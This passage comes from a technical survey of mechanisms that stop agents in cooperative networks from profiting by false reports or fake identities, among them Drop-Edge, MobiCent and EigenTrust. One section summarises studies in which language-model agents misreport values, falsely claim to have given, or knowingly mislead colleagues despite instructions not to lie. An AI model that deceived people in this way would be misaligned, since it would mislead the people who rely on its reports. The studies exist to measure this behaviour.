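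The proposed remedy was tit-for-tat, in which each device carries as much traffic for a neighbour as the neighbour carries for it. With this rule, selfish devices delivered at least 60% as much as fully cooperative ones. Even among cooperative devices, the rule reduced deliveries by 7% to 20%, because two neighbours don't always need equal amounts of help.

Strict tit-for-tat could never start, since neither device has carried anything for the other when they first meet. Shevade and colleagues therefore added "generosity", which lets a neighbour send slightly more than it has earned. They also added "contrition" to prevent cycles of retaliation. Suppose a broken connection stops B from delivering A's messages, and A responds by carrying fewer of B's. Without contrition, B would then carry fewer of A's, and the two could keep retaliating long after the connection was restored. With contrition,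 B treats A's response as justified and keeps carrying A's messages. In some cases, generosity and contrition together delivered up to 30% more than generosity alone.

Giving credit for forwarding requires evidence that it happened. When a message arrives, the destination sends out an acknowledgement that includes the signed route. Each device on the route then credits the next one for carrying its traffic. This method relies on evidence of successful forwarding rather than detection of failures because a sender usually cannot watch a carrier after they part.

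To help choose routes, devices also report how long messages wait on each of their links and how much each link can carry. Shevade and colleagues assume that these reports are honest and leave securing them to later work. Tit-for-tat therefore penalizes devices for failing to forward messages, but not for false reports. If D attracts messages with false claims and then fails to deliver them, it earns no credit and loses service in return, but the messages are already lost. The penalty also does not deter an attacker that never needs others to carry its messages.

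### What language-model agents report

Several experiments have tested whether language-model agents report truthfully when they have a reason not to. None involved agents reporting their past work to win tasks, so A cannot use the results to estimate how often an agent like D would lie about its record.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied gossip using a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. If nobody else learns what the donor did, a self-interested donor gives nothing. If the recipient truthfully tells everyone, other agents can refuse to help donors that gave nothing. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so a donor that gives nothing saves *c* now but misses *b* in the next round. Giving can therefore be worthwhile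 when the discount factor *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, provided the game has no known end.

The recipient loses nothing by telling the truth, because it has already received its benefit or been refused. But the theory does not guarantee truthful reports, and an outcome in which every agent gives nothing and ignores gossip is also stable. Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors gave when the game had no known end.

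| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised giving for every model, though the three lowest averages varied a lot between runs. Agents occasionally praised donors that had refused or criticised ones that had given. The researchers also added two agents that never gave, falsely praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two.

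In an extension, donors could report on their own behaviour. Models that reasoned well mostly gave and reported honestly, while some weaker ones refused to give but claimed they had, and earned less in the long run as a result. These findings suggest that models can respond to the loss of future help, at least when someone directly observes each action and reports it to everyone. A failed task is often harder to recognise than a refused donation.

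Huang and colleagues had two agents explore a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. One agent could see the values and reported them to the other, which could not check them and chose its cell first. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Across eight runs, 72 of the 128 values that the informed agent reported (56%) were false, with the share in each run ranging from 37.5% to 75%.

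In one case, the informed agent reported a cell worth 1 as worth 2 and a cell worth 2 as worth 0. The other agent took the first cell and left the better one for the informed agent. The team still scored 3, so the lie did not conflict with the shared goal. X would be in a similar position if it steered A away from B to keep B free for itself, even if X and A agreed about almost everything else. But all eight runs used the same incentives, so the experiment cannot show how many of the false values were ordinary errors.

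*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports false claims about suitability for a task. In a simulated company, personal agents staffed two projects on behalf of four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague privately that they would not work with Bob because he had harassed them. One of them had to join Bob's project. Their agents learned this from private messages, had instructions to keep such information secret, and were repeatedly pressed for reasons. An agent could lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or accept the project with Bob.

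The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, often about how well their employee suited the other project, and another 66 misled others using only true statements. Twenty of the 41 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. False claims were less common with the two closed models, at 4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

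Only 8 of the 41 false claims were entirely made up. Most started from something true, such as a real past project, and drew a conclusion that other messages contradicted. An agent with a genuine record could mislead in the same way by citing its successful translations to get assigned a question about visas.

These results come from one scenario, which the researchers designed so that honesty had a downside. They do not claim that the rates would be similar elsewhere. The agents were protecting their employees from harassment rather than earning a fee. The researchers also tested five of the models under stricter confidentiality rules, with and without an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. Nearly 30 of 100 agents made false claims whether or not they received this instruction. With it, the number that did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16.

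## Scoring and payment rules under which false reports do not pay

A can adopt a rule that removes D's reason to lie, rather than having to judge whether D has one. Accounting mechanisms do this by determining whose reports count, and payment schemes by setting what each agent earns.

### Scoring agents by the work they have done

Accounting mechanisms are designed for networks whose users work for one another without money, such as file-sharing networks. BitTorrent users, for example, mostly upload to whoever is uploading to them at that moment, so they have little reason to stay once they have their file. One early measurement found that more than 80% went offline immediately after their download finished. Earning credit for later downloads would give them a reason to keep sharing.

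An accounting mechanism estimates each agent's net contribution, which is the work it has done for others minus the work others have done for it. When several agents ask the same agent for help, it helps the one with the highest score. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) contrasts this with reputation, which averages opinions instead of adding up amounts of work. If X reports that D did 4 units of work for it, the report counts for D and against X. Nobody monitors the work, so the scores depend on what agents choose to report.

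### BarterCast and the lie that defeats it

In the early file-sharing network Kazaa, each user's program reported its own reputation, and a modified program, Kazaa Lite, simply reported a very high one. Meulpolder, Pouwelse and colleagues proposed a more careful method in *BarterCast* (2008) and built it into Tribler, a file-sharing program. Each agent records how much it has sent to and received from every other agent. It regularly sends its peers these amounts for the ten agents that have uploaded the most to it, but does not pass on what other agents have told it.

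A combines these messages with its own records into a graph, in which an arrow from D to X stands for the work D has done for X. It then calculates the maximum flow from D to A. This is the most that could pass from D to A if every arrow were a pipe with that capacity. A route carries no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and flows along separate routes add up. D's score is

(maximum flow from D to A) − (maximum flow from A to D).

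BarterCast rescales this to a score between −1 and 1, which does not change the ranking. Agents refuse to upload to peers whose score is too low. In simulations based on records from a real file-sharing community, free-riders' download speed fell to half that of sharers within a week.

Meulpolder and colleagues argue that exaggeration can have only a very limited effect. Agent A knows what agent D has done for it, so D cannot lie to A about that. If D exaggerates its work for a third agent, X, the flow from D to A through X still cannot exceed the work X has done for A.

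But the limit applies to each route separately, and D can lie about many routes at once. Seuken and colleagues give an example in which three agents have each done 10 units of work for A and D has done nothing for anyone. D claims to have worked for all three, and its score rises from 0 to 30. The three agents never dealt with D, so they have nothing to report that would contradict it.

D can also override a report that contradicts its own by claiming a larger amount. When two agents disagree about an amount, BarterCast uses the larger figure, because totals only grow and the larger one is normally more recent. Suppose A has exchanged 5 units in each direction with both D and B, and D and B have exchanged 2 units in each direction. Everyone's score is 0. If D now claims to have done 5 units for B instead of 2, D's score rises to 3 and B's falls to −3.

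Using the smaller figure would not help, because D could then deny the 2 units of work that B did for it, which would raise D's score to 2 and lower B's to −2. Under BarterCast, an agent's best policy is to claim that it did unlimited work and received none, whatever the others report.

### The Drop-Edge Mechanism

Drop-Edge, which Seuken and colleagues proposed as a replacement, ignores whatever the current candidates report. The candidates form A's choice set, and the amount A counts for any dealing depends on who took part in it:

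| Who took part | What A counts |
|---|---|
| A and another agent | A's own record |
| two candidates | 0 |
| one candidate and one agent outside the choice set | the outside agent's report |
| two agents outside the choice set | the larger of their two reports |

A treats a missing report as 0. It then calculates the scores from maximum flows, as in BarterCast, and chooses the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

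A rule is misreport-proof if no candidate can raise its own score or lower a rival's by misreporting. To see that Drop-Edge has this property, suppose D is a candidate and consider every report it could make:

1. D can report only on dealings in which it took part.
2. If the other party was A, A uses its own record.
3. If the other party was a rival candidate, A counts 0, whatever either of them reports.
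4. If the other party was outside the choice set, A uses that party's report.

Therefore, none of the amounts in A's graph come from D. D's reports cannot change the graph or the scores computed from it, so D gains nothing by lying.

In the original setting, the candidates want A to work for them, while in the running example they want A to give them a task. The proof covers both cases because it depends only on whose reports A counts.

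Suppose A is choosing between B and D. D says it has done 40 units of work for X, but X says D has done 4. B has done 10 units for A and 10 for X, as both B and X report. X has done 30 units for A, and no work has gone in the other direction.

| Candidate | Score under BarterCast | Score under Drop-Edge |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| D | 30 | 4 |

BarterCast accepts D's claim of 40 units but caps it at 30, the amount X has done for A, so D wins. Drop-Edge gives D a score of 4, so B wins. Under Drop-Edge, D would still score 4 if it claimed 1,000 units or none.

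### How much information the rule loses

Drop-Edge discards all dealings between candidates, including those that both sides reported truthfully. Suppose there are *n* agents and the choice set contains *m* of them, picked at random. If D is a candidate, each agent it has dealt with is also a candidate with probability (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). On average, A therefore counts

1 − (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

of D's true net contribution. This is 96% with 5 candidates among 100 agents, and more than 99.95% with 50 among 100,000. It approaches 100% as the population grows relative to the choice set.

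The maximum flow loses slightly more on longer routes, because a route counts only if every agent between D and A is outside the choice set. With 5 candidates among 100 agents, about 96% of the flow through one intermediary remains on average, and about 92% of the flow through two.

These results assume that reports are truthful and reach everyone through a central server. They also assume that the choice set is random, which is doubtful for specialised tasks. The candidates for a visa question will mostly be visa agents, which may often subcontract to one another. If D had done 80% of its work for rivals that were also candidates, A would count at most 20% of it. Seuken and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate average does not guarantee that A picks the best candidate on a particular occasion.

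Simulations of 100 agents compared Drop-Edge with BarterCast. Half the agents were cooperative and did a unit of work every round, and the other half were free-riders that worked every second round. An agent with work to give chose among five random candidates, using the scores 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. When nobody lied, cooperative agents received less than 5% more work under BarterCast than under Drop-Edge, so discarding reports lost them little work.

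Some of the free-riders then began to lie under BarterCast. When liars made up 10% of the population, each received about three times as much work as other agents. With a central server, which spreads every false report immediately, each received more than five times as much. Their advantage grew in a longer run of 500 rounds.

Under Drop-Edge, cooperative agents received almost twice as much work as free-riders, and exactly twice as much by the end of the longer run. But the simulated free-riders reported honestly, on the assumption that Drop-Edge gave them no reason to lie. In further runs where they lied anyway, cooperative agents received slightly less work as the number of liars grew, though Drop-Edge still clearly did better than BarterCast.

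Cooperative agents also did twice as much work as free-riders. Drop-Edge therefore made what agents received proportional to the work they did, but it did not make free-riding a losing strategy, because an agent that wanted little from the others could still do little for them.

Drop-Edge needs more computation than BarterCast because scores must be recalculated whenever the choice set changes. Seuken and colleagues were adding it to Tribler when they published. Pouwelse, one of BarterCast's designers, was still working on the general approach a decade later. *ConTrib* (de Vos and Pouwelse, 2021) applied work accounting to decentralised alternatives to large technology companies' services.

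### What Drop-Edge does not protect against

Drop-Edge only makes D indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Seuken and colleagues assume that an agent with nothing to gain from lying will report honestly, but an agent might keep its false records out of habit or because other delegators still use them.

D also depends entirely on X's report. If D did 40 units of work for X but X reports 4, A counts 4, and if X reports nothing, A counts nothing. The rule does not determine whether D or X is right.

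X is not a candidate, so the proof does not cover its reports. If X wants to keep B free for its own tasks, it can report that D did 30 units for it and B did none. D's score is then 30 and B's is 10, and A gives D the task. X might also be another identity of D's. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) shows that Drop-Edge cannot prevent this manipulation.

Choosing delegates by score creates another problem. In file sharing, the winner receives work, so its score falls and others get their turn, whereas a winning delegate does work, which raises its score and makes it more likely to win again. D can exploit this when it isn't a candidate. By understating the work B did for it, D can get A to choose C over B, and B will then have a shorter record when it next competes with D. Drop-Edge is misreport-proof for each choice separately, but a lie about one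 choice can affect later ones.

Like EBR's encounter values, the scores reflect only how much an agent has done, not how well. This matters less for file sharing, where one correct copy of a file is as good as another.

A could keep Drop-Edge's rule about whose reports to count and apply it to results instead of amounts. Suppose X reports that D succeeded in two of its four tasks. A counts X's report at full weight, ignores D's, and estimates D's success rate at 3/6 = 0.50, below the threshold of 0.65. The same proof applies because D still supplies none of the numbers. A depends on X's honesty as much as before, and now also on X's ability to judge whether a task succeeded.

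### Paying message carriers without rewarding invented ones

Payments can also discourage false reports by making them unprofitable. *MobiCent* (Chen and Chan, 2010) describes a payment scheme for networks in which mobile devices carry data for one another. A client asks for a file, carriers pass copies along, and the client pays the carriers on a route that brings it a copy.

Suppose the client pays 3 cents, split equally among the carriers on the first successful route. If B passes the data to C and C delivers it, each earns 1.5 cents. B can manipulate this in two ways:

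- Edge insertion: B invents a carrier and claims to have passed the data through it. The route now appears to have three carriers, so B collects 2 cents and C gets 1.
- Edge hiding: B acts as if it never met C and keeps the data, hoping to meet the client itself and earn all 3 cents.

Inventing carriers and hiding contacts can both stop data from arriving. Suppose a carrier needs at least 1 cent to take part, so that routes can have at most three carriers. An invented carrier then takes the place of a real one. In an example by Chen and Chan, this cuts the chance of delivery from 100% to little more than 50%. In another, a carrier hides a contact, and the chance of delivery falls from 100% to that carrier's own chance of meeting the client, which is slightly better than two in three. Both lies are very hard to detect because usually nobody else is in range when two devices meet.

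To prevent edge insertion, the payments have to satisfy two conditions. Let *r*(*n*) be the smallest payment to any carrier on a route with *n* carriers, and *c*(*n*) what the client pays. A carrier that invents another collects two payments for a longer route, so these must not exceed the one it would have received honestly:

2*r*(*n* + 1) ≤ *r*(*n*).

The client can also pose as an extra carrier to recover part of what it pays. The added charge for the longer route must therefore be at least as large as the payment it would collect:

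*c*(*n* + 1) ≥ *c*(*n*) + *r*(*n* + 1).

Together these make long routes expensive. If carriers on a route of length *n* need at least 1 cent each, those on the next shorter route need at least 2, then 4, and so on. These increases add up, so the client must pay at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n* − 1) = 2^*n* − 1 cents, which is 7 cents for three carriers and 1,023 for ten.

MobiCent sets a maximum route length *N*. Each carrier on a route of length *n* receives (2 + *ε*)^(*N* − *n*) cents, where *ε* is a very small positive number, and the client pays (2 + *ε*)^*N* − (2 + *ε*)^(*N* − *n*). With *N* = 3 and *ε* left out, the amounts are:

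| Carriers on the route | Each carrier receives | Client pays | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | 4 cents | 0 |
| 2 | 2 cents | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| 3 | 1 cent | 7 cents | 4 cents |

A single carrier that invents a second one still receives 2 + 2 = 4 cents, and the small *ε* turns this into a slight loss. A client that poses as a second carrier pays 6 cents and gets 2 back, so it gains nothing either. Chen and Chan suggest that the surplus could partly pay for running the system.

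The last carrier on a route does best by being honest, whatever the earlier ones did. The carrier before it expects this and so also does best by being honest, and so on back to the first carrier. An irrational carrier further along could change what is best for an earlier one, so the guarantee depends on carriers expecting one another to be rational.

### Making hidden contacts unprofitable

These payments do not stop B from hiding its meeting with C, because hiding changes which routes reach the client. MobiCent therefore also controls which route's carriers are paid. A client that wants to pay as little as possible waits until the deadline, or until a route with only one carrier appears, and then pays the carriers on the shortest route it has seen. If a carrier on that route hides a contact, it may drop out of the paid route or end up on one that is no shorter, so its payment cannot rise.

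A client in a hurry can get the data as soon as the first route succeeds. It pays more at the start and gets 1 cent back for each useful later route it reports. The later routes determine which carriers receive money. Suppose the first route went through B, C and D, the second through B and C, and the third through B alone. The second route removes D from the payment and the third removes C, so B receives 4 cents. The refunds give the client a reason to keep reporting routes after it has the data.

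Both versions need a trusted third party, an authority that shares a secret key with every participant. Each carrier encrypts the data with a fresh key before passing it on and attaches that key in a form only the authority can read. When the data arrives, the client has to pay the authority for the keys. The client cannot leave out a carrier, because it needs every carrier's key to decrypt the data. Carriers can forward data without contacting the authority, but the client needs a separate connection to it, such as a slow mobile-phone link.

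Chen and Chan simulated MobiCent using recorded contacts between people and between buses. In the network of people, routes limited to three carriers still achieved more than 95% of the deliveries possible without a limit, and the results for buses were similar. In the comparison scheme, carriers shared a fixed 3 cents and switched to cheating when past experience suggested that it paid more. Only about 20% were still honest after ten rounds, and deliveries fell by about 20%. Under MobiCent, every carrier cheated at first, but all were honest after four rounds.

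With three carriers allowed, the patient client paid an average of 5.1 to 5.4 cents and the impatient one 10.7 to 12.0, but the patient client waited more than twice as long. The simulated carriers could cheat only by inserting or hiding contacts, so the simulation tested the scheme only against the manipulations it was designed to prevent.

An agent that subcontracts could manipulate payments as a carrier could. If A paid every agent in a chain of subcontractors, D could invent a subcontractor and collect twice. Under MobiCent's conditions, A would have to at least halve the payment to each agent whenever the chain grew by one. A may be able to afford this for two or three agents, but not for a long chain.

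### Making carriers buy the messages they want

MobiCent leaves the choice of carrier to the routing protocol, so a carrier could still exaggerate its chance of delivery to attract more messages. In *A Bargaining-Based Approach for Incentive-Compatible Message Forwarding in Opportunistic Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues designed a scheme for protocols that rely on these reports, such as PRoPHET. A carrier must buy a message before carrying it, and the sender pays a fixed amount to whoever delivers it.

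Suppose that payment is 100, A's chance of delivering the message is 0.18, and B's is 0.50. The message is then worth 18 to A and 50 to B. Say that sending it costs A 2 and receiving it costs B 2. The scheme leads them to agree on the price

(A's value + B's value + A's sending cost − B's receiving cost) / 2 = (18 + 50 + 2 − 2)/2 = 34.

A and B each gain 14, apart from small fees and the cost of bargaining. Without further rules, A could demand nearly the whole gain, leaving B with a loss after the cost of bargaining. To prevent this, A must pay a transaction fee that is very small up to a price of 34 and then rises by nearly 2 for every extra 1 that A charges, so asking for more than 34 leaves A worse off. Wu and colleagues prove that in the only equilibrium, A immediately proposes a price of 34 and B accepts.

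Having to buy the message makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose D has a 0.10 chance of delivering the message but claims to be certain. The price rises to (18 + 100)/2 = 59, but the message is worth only 10 to D, so D loses 51 on average, including its receiving cost. D cannot easily resell the message, since no agent can claim a better chance than certainty. An attacker could still buy messages to destroy them, but it would have to pay for each one.

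However, the proof assumes that the reported chances are true, and a buyer can gain by understating its own. If B claims 0.30 instead of 0.50, the price falls from 34 to 24. Wu and colleagues address this with a credit clearance centre that holds every agent's account. Each seller submits the receipt with its own reported chance and the buyer's. If B claims 0.30 when buying and 0.50 when reselling, the two receipts conflict, and the centre fines both B and the agent that sold it the message, even if that seller was honest.

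The argument that this stops misreporting is only informal. B could claim 0.30 both times. If it resells the message to an agent with a chance of 0.70, it receives 50 instead of 60, which cancels the 10 it saved when buying. But if B delivers the message itself, it collects the full 100 and keeps the 10, and its reports never conflict. Even with the check, lying therefore seems profitable for carriers that expect to deliver the message themselves, as long as A still chooses to sell to them.

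In simulations with 10 to 40 mobile devices, the devices delivered 11% to 23% more messages when all of them cooperated than when 30% refused to carry messages for others, and 29% to 76% more than when 70% refused. The simulations did not test false reports, since each device either followed the scheme or stayed out of it.

### What a payment authority would need to know

A can calculate Drop-Edge scores without any authority, although a central server makes it easier to collect reports. Both payment schemes need an authority that every agent trusts with its money. MobiCent's authority must also keep the participants' keys secret and be available when data arrives. The clearance centre can wait for receipts until agents next have an internet connection, but it must be able to impose fines that agents cannot escape.

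Such an authority could change what D gains from a false history. If D had to pay a deposit for each task and got it back, with a fee, only on success, it would lose by failing. D would then no longer have a reason to take work it does badly, and A would not need to see D's history.

But someone would have to decide whether each task had succeeded. In MobiCent, the client can check that the decrypted data is intact, and if it complains, the authority can examine the encrypted data and the carriers' signatures. There is no such test for an answer to a visa question, so A could use a correct answer, report a failure and keep D's deposit. The authority would now need to know whether A was telling the truth.

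## Fake identities that vouch for one another

Drop-Edge ignores D's reports while D is a candidate, but it counts reports from agents outside the choice set, and D can create such agents. Suppose D creates ten identities, each of which reports that D has done 4 units of work for it. None of them is a candidate, so Drop-Edge counts all ten reports, and A's records show 40 units of work that nobody did. If A added up the amounts, D's score would rise from 4 to 44, above B's 20. The rule is still misreport-proof, because no candidate made a false report.

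*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same attack on shared reviews. One agent registers many identities, which vouch for one another until the agent appears to have many independent customers. The attack works because the reputation system bases trust on the number of endorsers and cannot detect that they all belong to one agent.

### What maximum flow prevents

Drop-Edge calculates D's score by maximum flow rather than by adding up the amounts, and every route to A has to end with an agent that has worked for A. X has worked for A, so D's 4 units for X count. The ten identities have done nothing for A, so the routes through them do not reach A and D's score stays at 4. *AgentValve* states the general principle that an attacker can create any number of identities and exaggerate the links between them without increasing the capacity that honest agents extend to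 the group.

The defence fails if the ten identities can invent links to X. Drop-Edge counts the larger of two reports when neither party is a candidate, so each identity could claim to have done 4 units of work for X, whatever X reports. D's flow through X would then rise to 30, the most X can pass on, and D would beat B. A can prevent this by counting only what the recipient of the work reports. The rule would still be misreport-proof, because neither party is a candidate.

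With that change, D has to do real work to gain influence. It needs 17 more units to overtake B, and it can do them for A, or for X if X reports them. D gains no advantage by doing the work under a false name instead of its own.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, estimated what such influence would cost in a real market. They did the research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied. AI agents made these 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, over 157 days through x402, a protocol for paying online services automatically. In their method, a buyer rates an unfamiliar provider by looking for other buyers that use both that provider and one the first buyer already pays. These shared connections form routes from the buyer to the unfamiliar provider, and the amounts paid set the capacity of each route.

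An attacker can move money between its own identities for little more than the transaction fee. But one of those identities has to buy something from a provider the target already uses before it can appear on a route. The version of the rating tested used a relaxed form of maximum flow, because plain maximum flow can give many providers the same score. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating this version cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever similar customers have bought.

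The 20% may be too high because it counts the attacker's purchases as a complete loss, even though the attacker receives the services it pays for. It also assumes that none of the buyer's existing providers is helping the attacker. A provider that was helping could return the attacker's money.

X could also help D by falsely reporting 30 units of work, as in the earlier example. Maximum flow caps D's score at 30, but D has done no extra work and only has to make the lie worthwhile for X. X can reuse the same 30 units to vouch for any number of other agents.

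### One earned score, many identities

D can do this without X. Suppose D does 20 units of honest work for A. It then stays out of the next choice set, enters ten new identities as candidates and reports that each has done 20 units for it. Since D is not a candidate, Drop-Edge counts its reports. All ten identities score 20, the same as B, and A breaks the tie at random. A picks one of D's identities ten times out of eleven, whereas it would have picked D half the time if D had competed under its own name. If one identity fails a task and A stops using it, the other nine keep their scores.

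Maximum flow doesn't prevent this because it limits each identity's score separately. Seuken and Parkes explain that fake identities matter less in web search, where a site's owner wants that site to rank highly and doesn't care how the fake pages linking to it rank. In a network where agents work for one another, every identity with a good score is valuable.

In their 2011 paper, they proved that a scoring rule cannot prevent such attacks if it has four properties:

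1. Adding an agent with no recorded dealings leaves all other scores unchanged.
2. Scores depend on agents' records and not on their names.
3. In at least one situation, a single good report from an agent that A has dealt with raises a stranger above the default score.
4. The rule is misreport-proof.

The proof uses a file-sharing network, where the candidates want A to work for them. Suppose D has worked for A, and an honest stranger then works for D. D reports this truthfully, and A agrees to work for the stranger. Now suppose D creates a fake identity instead. This changes nobody's score, by the first property, and A cannot distinguish the fake identity from the stranger, by the second. If D makes the same report about the fake identity, A therefore works for it. A misreport-proof rule cannot punish D for this report, because it would then also punish D for reporting truthfully about the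 stranger. Once the fake identity has used up its score, D can create another.

Seuken and Parkes call an attack passive if the fake identities do no work and active if some of them do. They also classify attacks by the ratio of the free work an attacker receives to the work it puts in. An attack is strongly beneficial if the attacker puts in no work or can repeat the attack so that this ratio grows without limit. It is weakly beneficial if the ratio stays below some fixed number. For example, D could have a fake identity do some work for A and then report that B owes it a great deal. B's score falls and D wins for a while, but D's own score falls as it receives help, and repeating the attack requires more real work.

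Giving up the third property allows some protection. A could calculate each candidate's score with every group of up to *K* other agents left out, and use the lowest result. If A added up the amounts and set *K* at 10, D's score would fall from 44 to 4 and B's from 20 to 10, so B would win. But with twenty fake identities instead of ten, D's score would return to 44. This method also discards a lot of honest evidence. If agents deal with one another at random, the chance of having *K* reports about a given agent falls exponentially as *K* grows.

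### Whether the attack is really free

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found a mistake in the 2011 proof. The proof treats the attack as requiring no work, although A would have ignored D's report if D had not already worked for A. If that earlier work is counted against the attacker's gain, a single fake identity that receives a limited amount of help is weakly beneficial at best. Stannat and colleagues write that Seuken and Parkes agreed. All four authors, including Pouwelse of the BarterCast team, were at Delft University of Technology.

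They restored the result by adding the condition that creating more fake identities alongside the first must not lower the first one's score. D then has to work only once, and its gain grows with the number of identities. BarterCast meets this condition, as does Drop-Edge in the example with ten candidates. D can also arrange its identities in a chain, in which each claims to have worked for the one before. Measured by the identities' total score, this is strongly beneficial if later identities in the chain score no lower than earlier ones.

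A rule could resist strongly beneficial attacks by reversing these conditions. The combined score of identities that depend on the same agent must not exceed what one of them would have received alone, and the total score along a chain must stay finite however long the chain gets. Stannat and colleagues also require, among other things, that an agent gets a score only if a path of recorded work connects it to the agent doing the scoring. If D's ten identities had to share its 20 units equally, each would score 2 and B would win, but ten honest agents that had done real work for D would also score only 2 each.

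Limiting scores does not always limit the work an attacker receives. Scores in personalised PageRank, a method adapted from ranking web pages, cannot exceed 1. But Stannat and colleagues cite an attack in which one fake identity, with very large invented dealings in both directions, still lets the attacker receive unlimited work. Their guarantee therefore extends to work received only if limited scores also imply limited work.

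### Trust that runs out

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already counted the attacker's earlier work as part of what an attack requires, so the Delft objection does not affect their later result. They distinguish strong from weak transitive trust. With strong transitive trust, once D has done enough for A, A will accept any number of agents that D vouches for. With weak transitive trust, A only has to accept one. Any misreport-proof rule with the first two properties and strong transitive trust allows strongly beneficial attacks, and Drop-Edge is such a rule.

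The paper presents a variant of Drop-Edge that has weak transitive trust and prevents strongly beneficial attacks. A keeps a separate trust balance for each agent that has worked for it:

1. When D does a unit of work for A, D's balance rises by 1.
2. When A does a unit of work for an agent whose score depends on D, D's balance falls by 1.
3. When A scores an agent that D vouches for, D's balance limits how much can flow through D.

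If D does 10 units of work for A, its fake identities can receive at most 10 units before its balance runs out. But D's own score is still 10, so it can then receive another 10 units under its own name. D can therefore get 20 units for the 10 it did, however many identities it creates, which makes the attack weakly beneficial.

This protection also limits honest recommendations. If D truthfully vouches for twenty good agents, A will do only 10 units of work for them in total before D has to work for A again.

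A second variant removes the remaining gain by also reducing D's own score whenever A works for an agent that D vouched for. But D then loses by making a truthful recommendation, so it is better off making none. Seuken and Parkes prove that this conflict is unavoidable, because no rule with the first two properties can simultaneously be misreport-proof, have even weak transitive trust and prevent weakly beneficial attacks.

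Credit networks involve the same trade-off. An agent that vouches for another must pay the other's debts, so it gains nothing by vouching for a fake identity. These networks need agents that already trust each other enough to take that risk, whereas in Seuken and Parkes's setting trust comes only from past work. Their scheme needs a trusted centre to collect the reports and calculate the scores. It also assumes that all agents do work of equal quality, but A does not know whether they do. Seuken and Parkes describe the first variant as a proof of concept and did not test it.

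### EigenTrust and a version for AI agents

Maximum flow gives each delegator its own view of other agents. EigenTrust, an older method from file sharing, calculates one set of scores for the whole network. Each agent divides a total of 1 among the agents it has dealt with, according to how satisfied it was. An agent's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' own scores. The calculation repeats until the scores settle:

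new scores = (1 − *α*) × (ratings weighted by old scores) + *α* × starting trust.

The starting trust usually goes to a few agents that the network's operators already know to be honest. It limits what a ring of fake identities can gain by praising one another. Suppose honest agents pass an amount *I* of trust into the ring in each round, and the ring passes none back. Its total trust *T* settles where

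*T* = (1 − *α*)(*T* + *I*), or *T* = (1 − *α*)*I*/*α*.

With *α* = 0.1, the ring ends up with 9*I*, ten times the 0.9*I* that a single honest agent would have if it received the same trust and passed it on to others. If no honest agent trusts any of the ring's members, the ring gets nothing. Two identities that rate only each other are enough to produce this tenfold gain, and adding more does not raise the total.

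*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust for an open network of AI agents. The adapted version, MG-EigenTrust, keeps separate scores for each kind of task and lets an agent carry some reputation between related kinds. An agent's starting trust depends partly on its stake, a deposit it can lose. To make agents accountable, the scheme derives each agent's identifier from its program, its configuration and the verified identity of its owner.

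One simulation had 100 agents and five kinds of task. The attackers first earned a reputation for writing code, with the help of praise from accomplices, and then moved to security reviews, where they did bad work. Fake newcomers joined them there.

| How agents chose providers | Attack success rate | Attackers' return |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.8% | 335% |
| EigenTrust, one score for all tasks | 37.6% | 652% |
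| EigenTrust, separate scores per task | 21.6% | 332% |
| MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% | −80% |
| MG-EigenTrust without loss of stakes | 33.3% | 566% |

Ordinary EigenTrust did worse than random choice because the attackers' reputation for writing code also won them security work. In an easier test where attackers could not move between tasks, EigenTrust cut their success rate from 14.1% under random choice to 3.9%.

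The last row shows that most of MG-EigenTrust's advantage came from taking attackers' stakes. Removing its adjustment for how closely tasks are related made almost no difference, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the two tasks in the attack were closely related. Taking a stake requires verified evidence of fraud, which the simulation assumed was available. A would not have such evidence for a wrong answer to a visa question. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55%, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is too high for real use.

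They tested the identity scheme separately and only for speed. Proving that an agent ran its registered code typically took 39 to 48 seconds for short outputs and 180 to 190 seconds for the longest ones, while checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. They did not test whether the scheme prevents one owner from running many agents. Each agent's public identifier is a scrambled code that includes a random number, so A could not tell from the identifiers alone that two agents had the same owner. Producing evidence of fraud, enforcing penalties on a blockchain and running the whole system together are also still proposals.

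### What an entry cost would have to be

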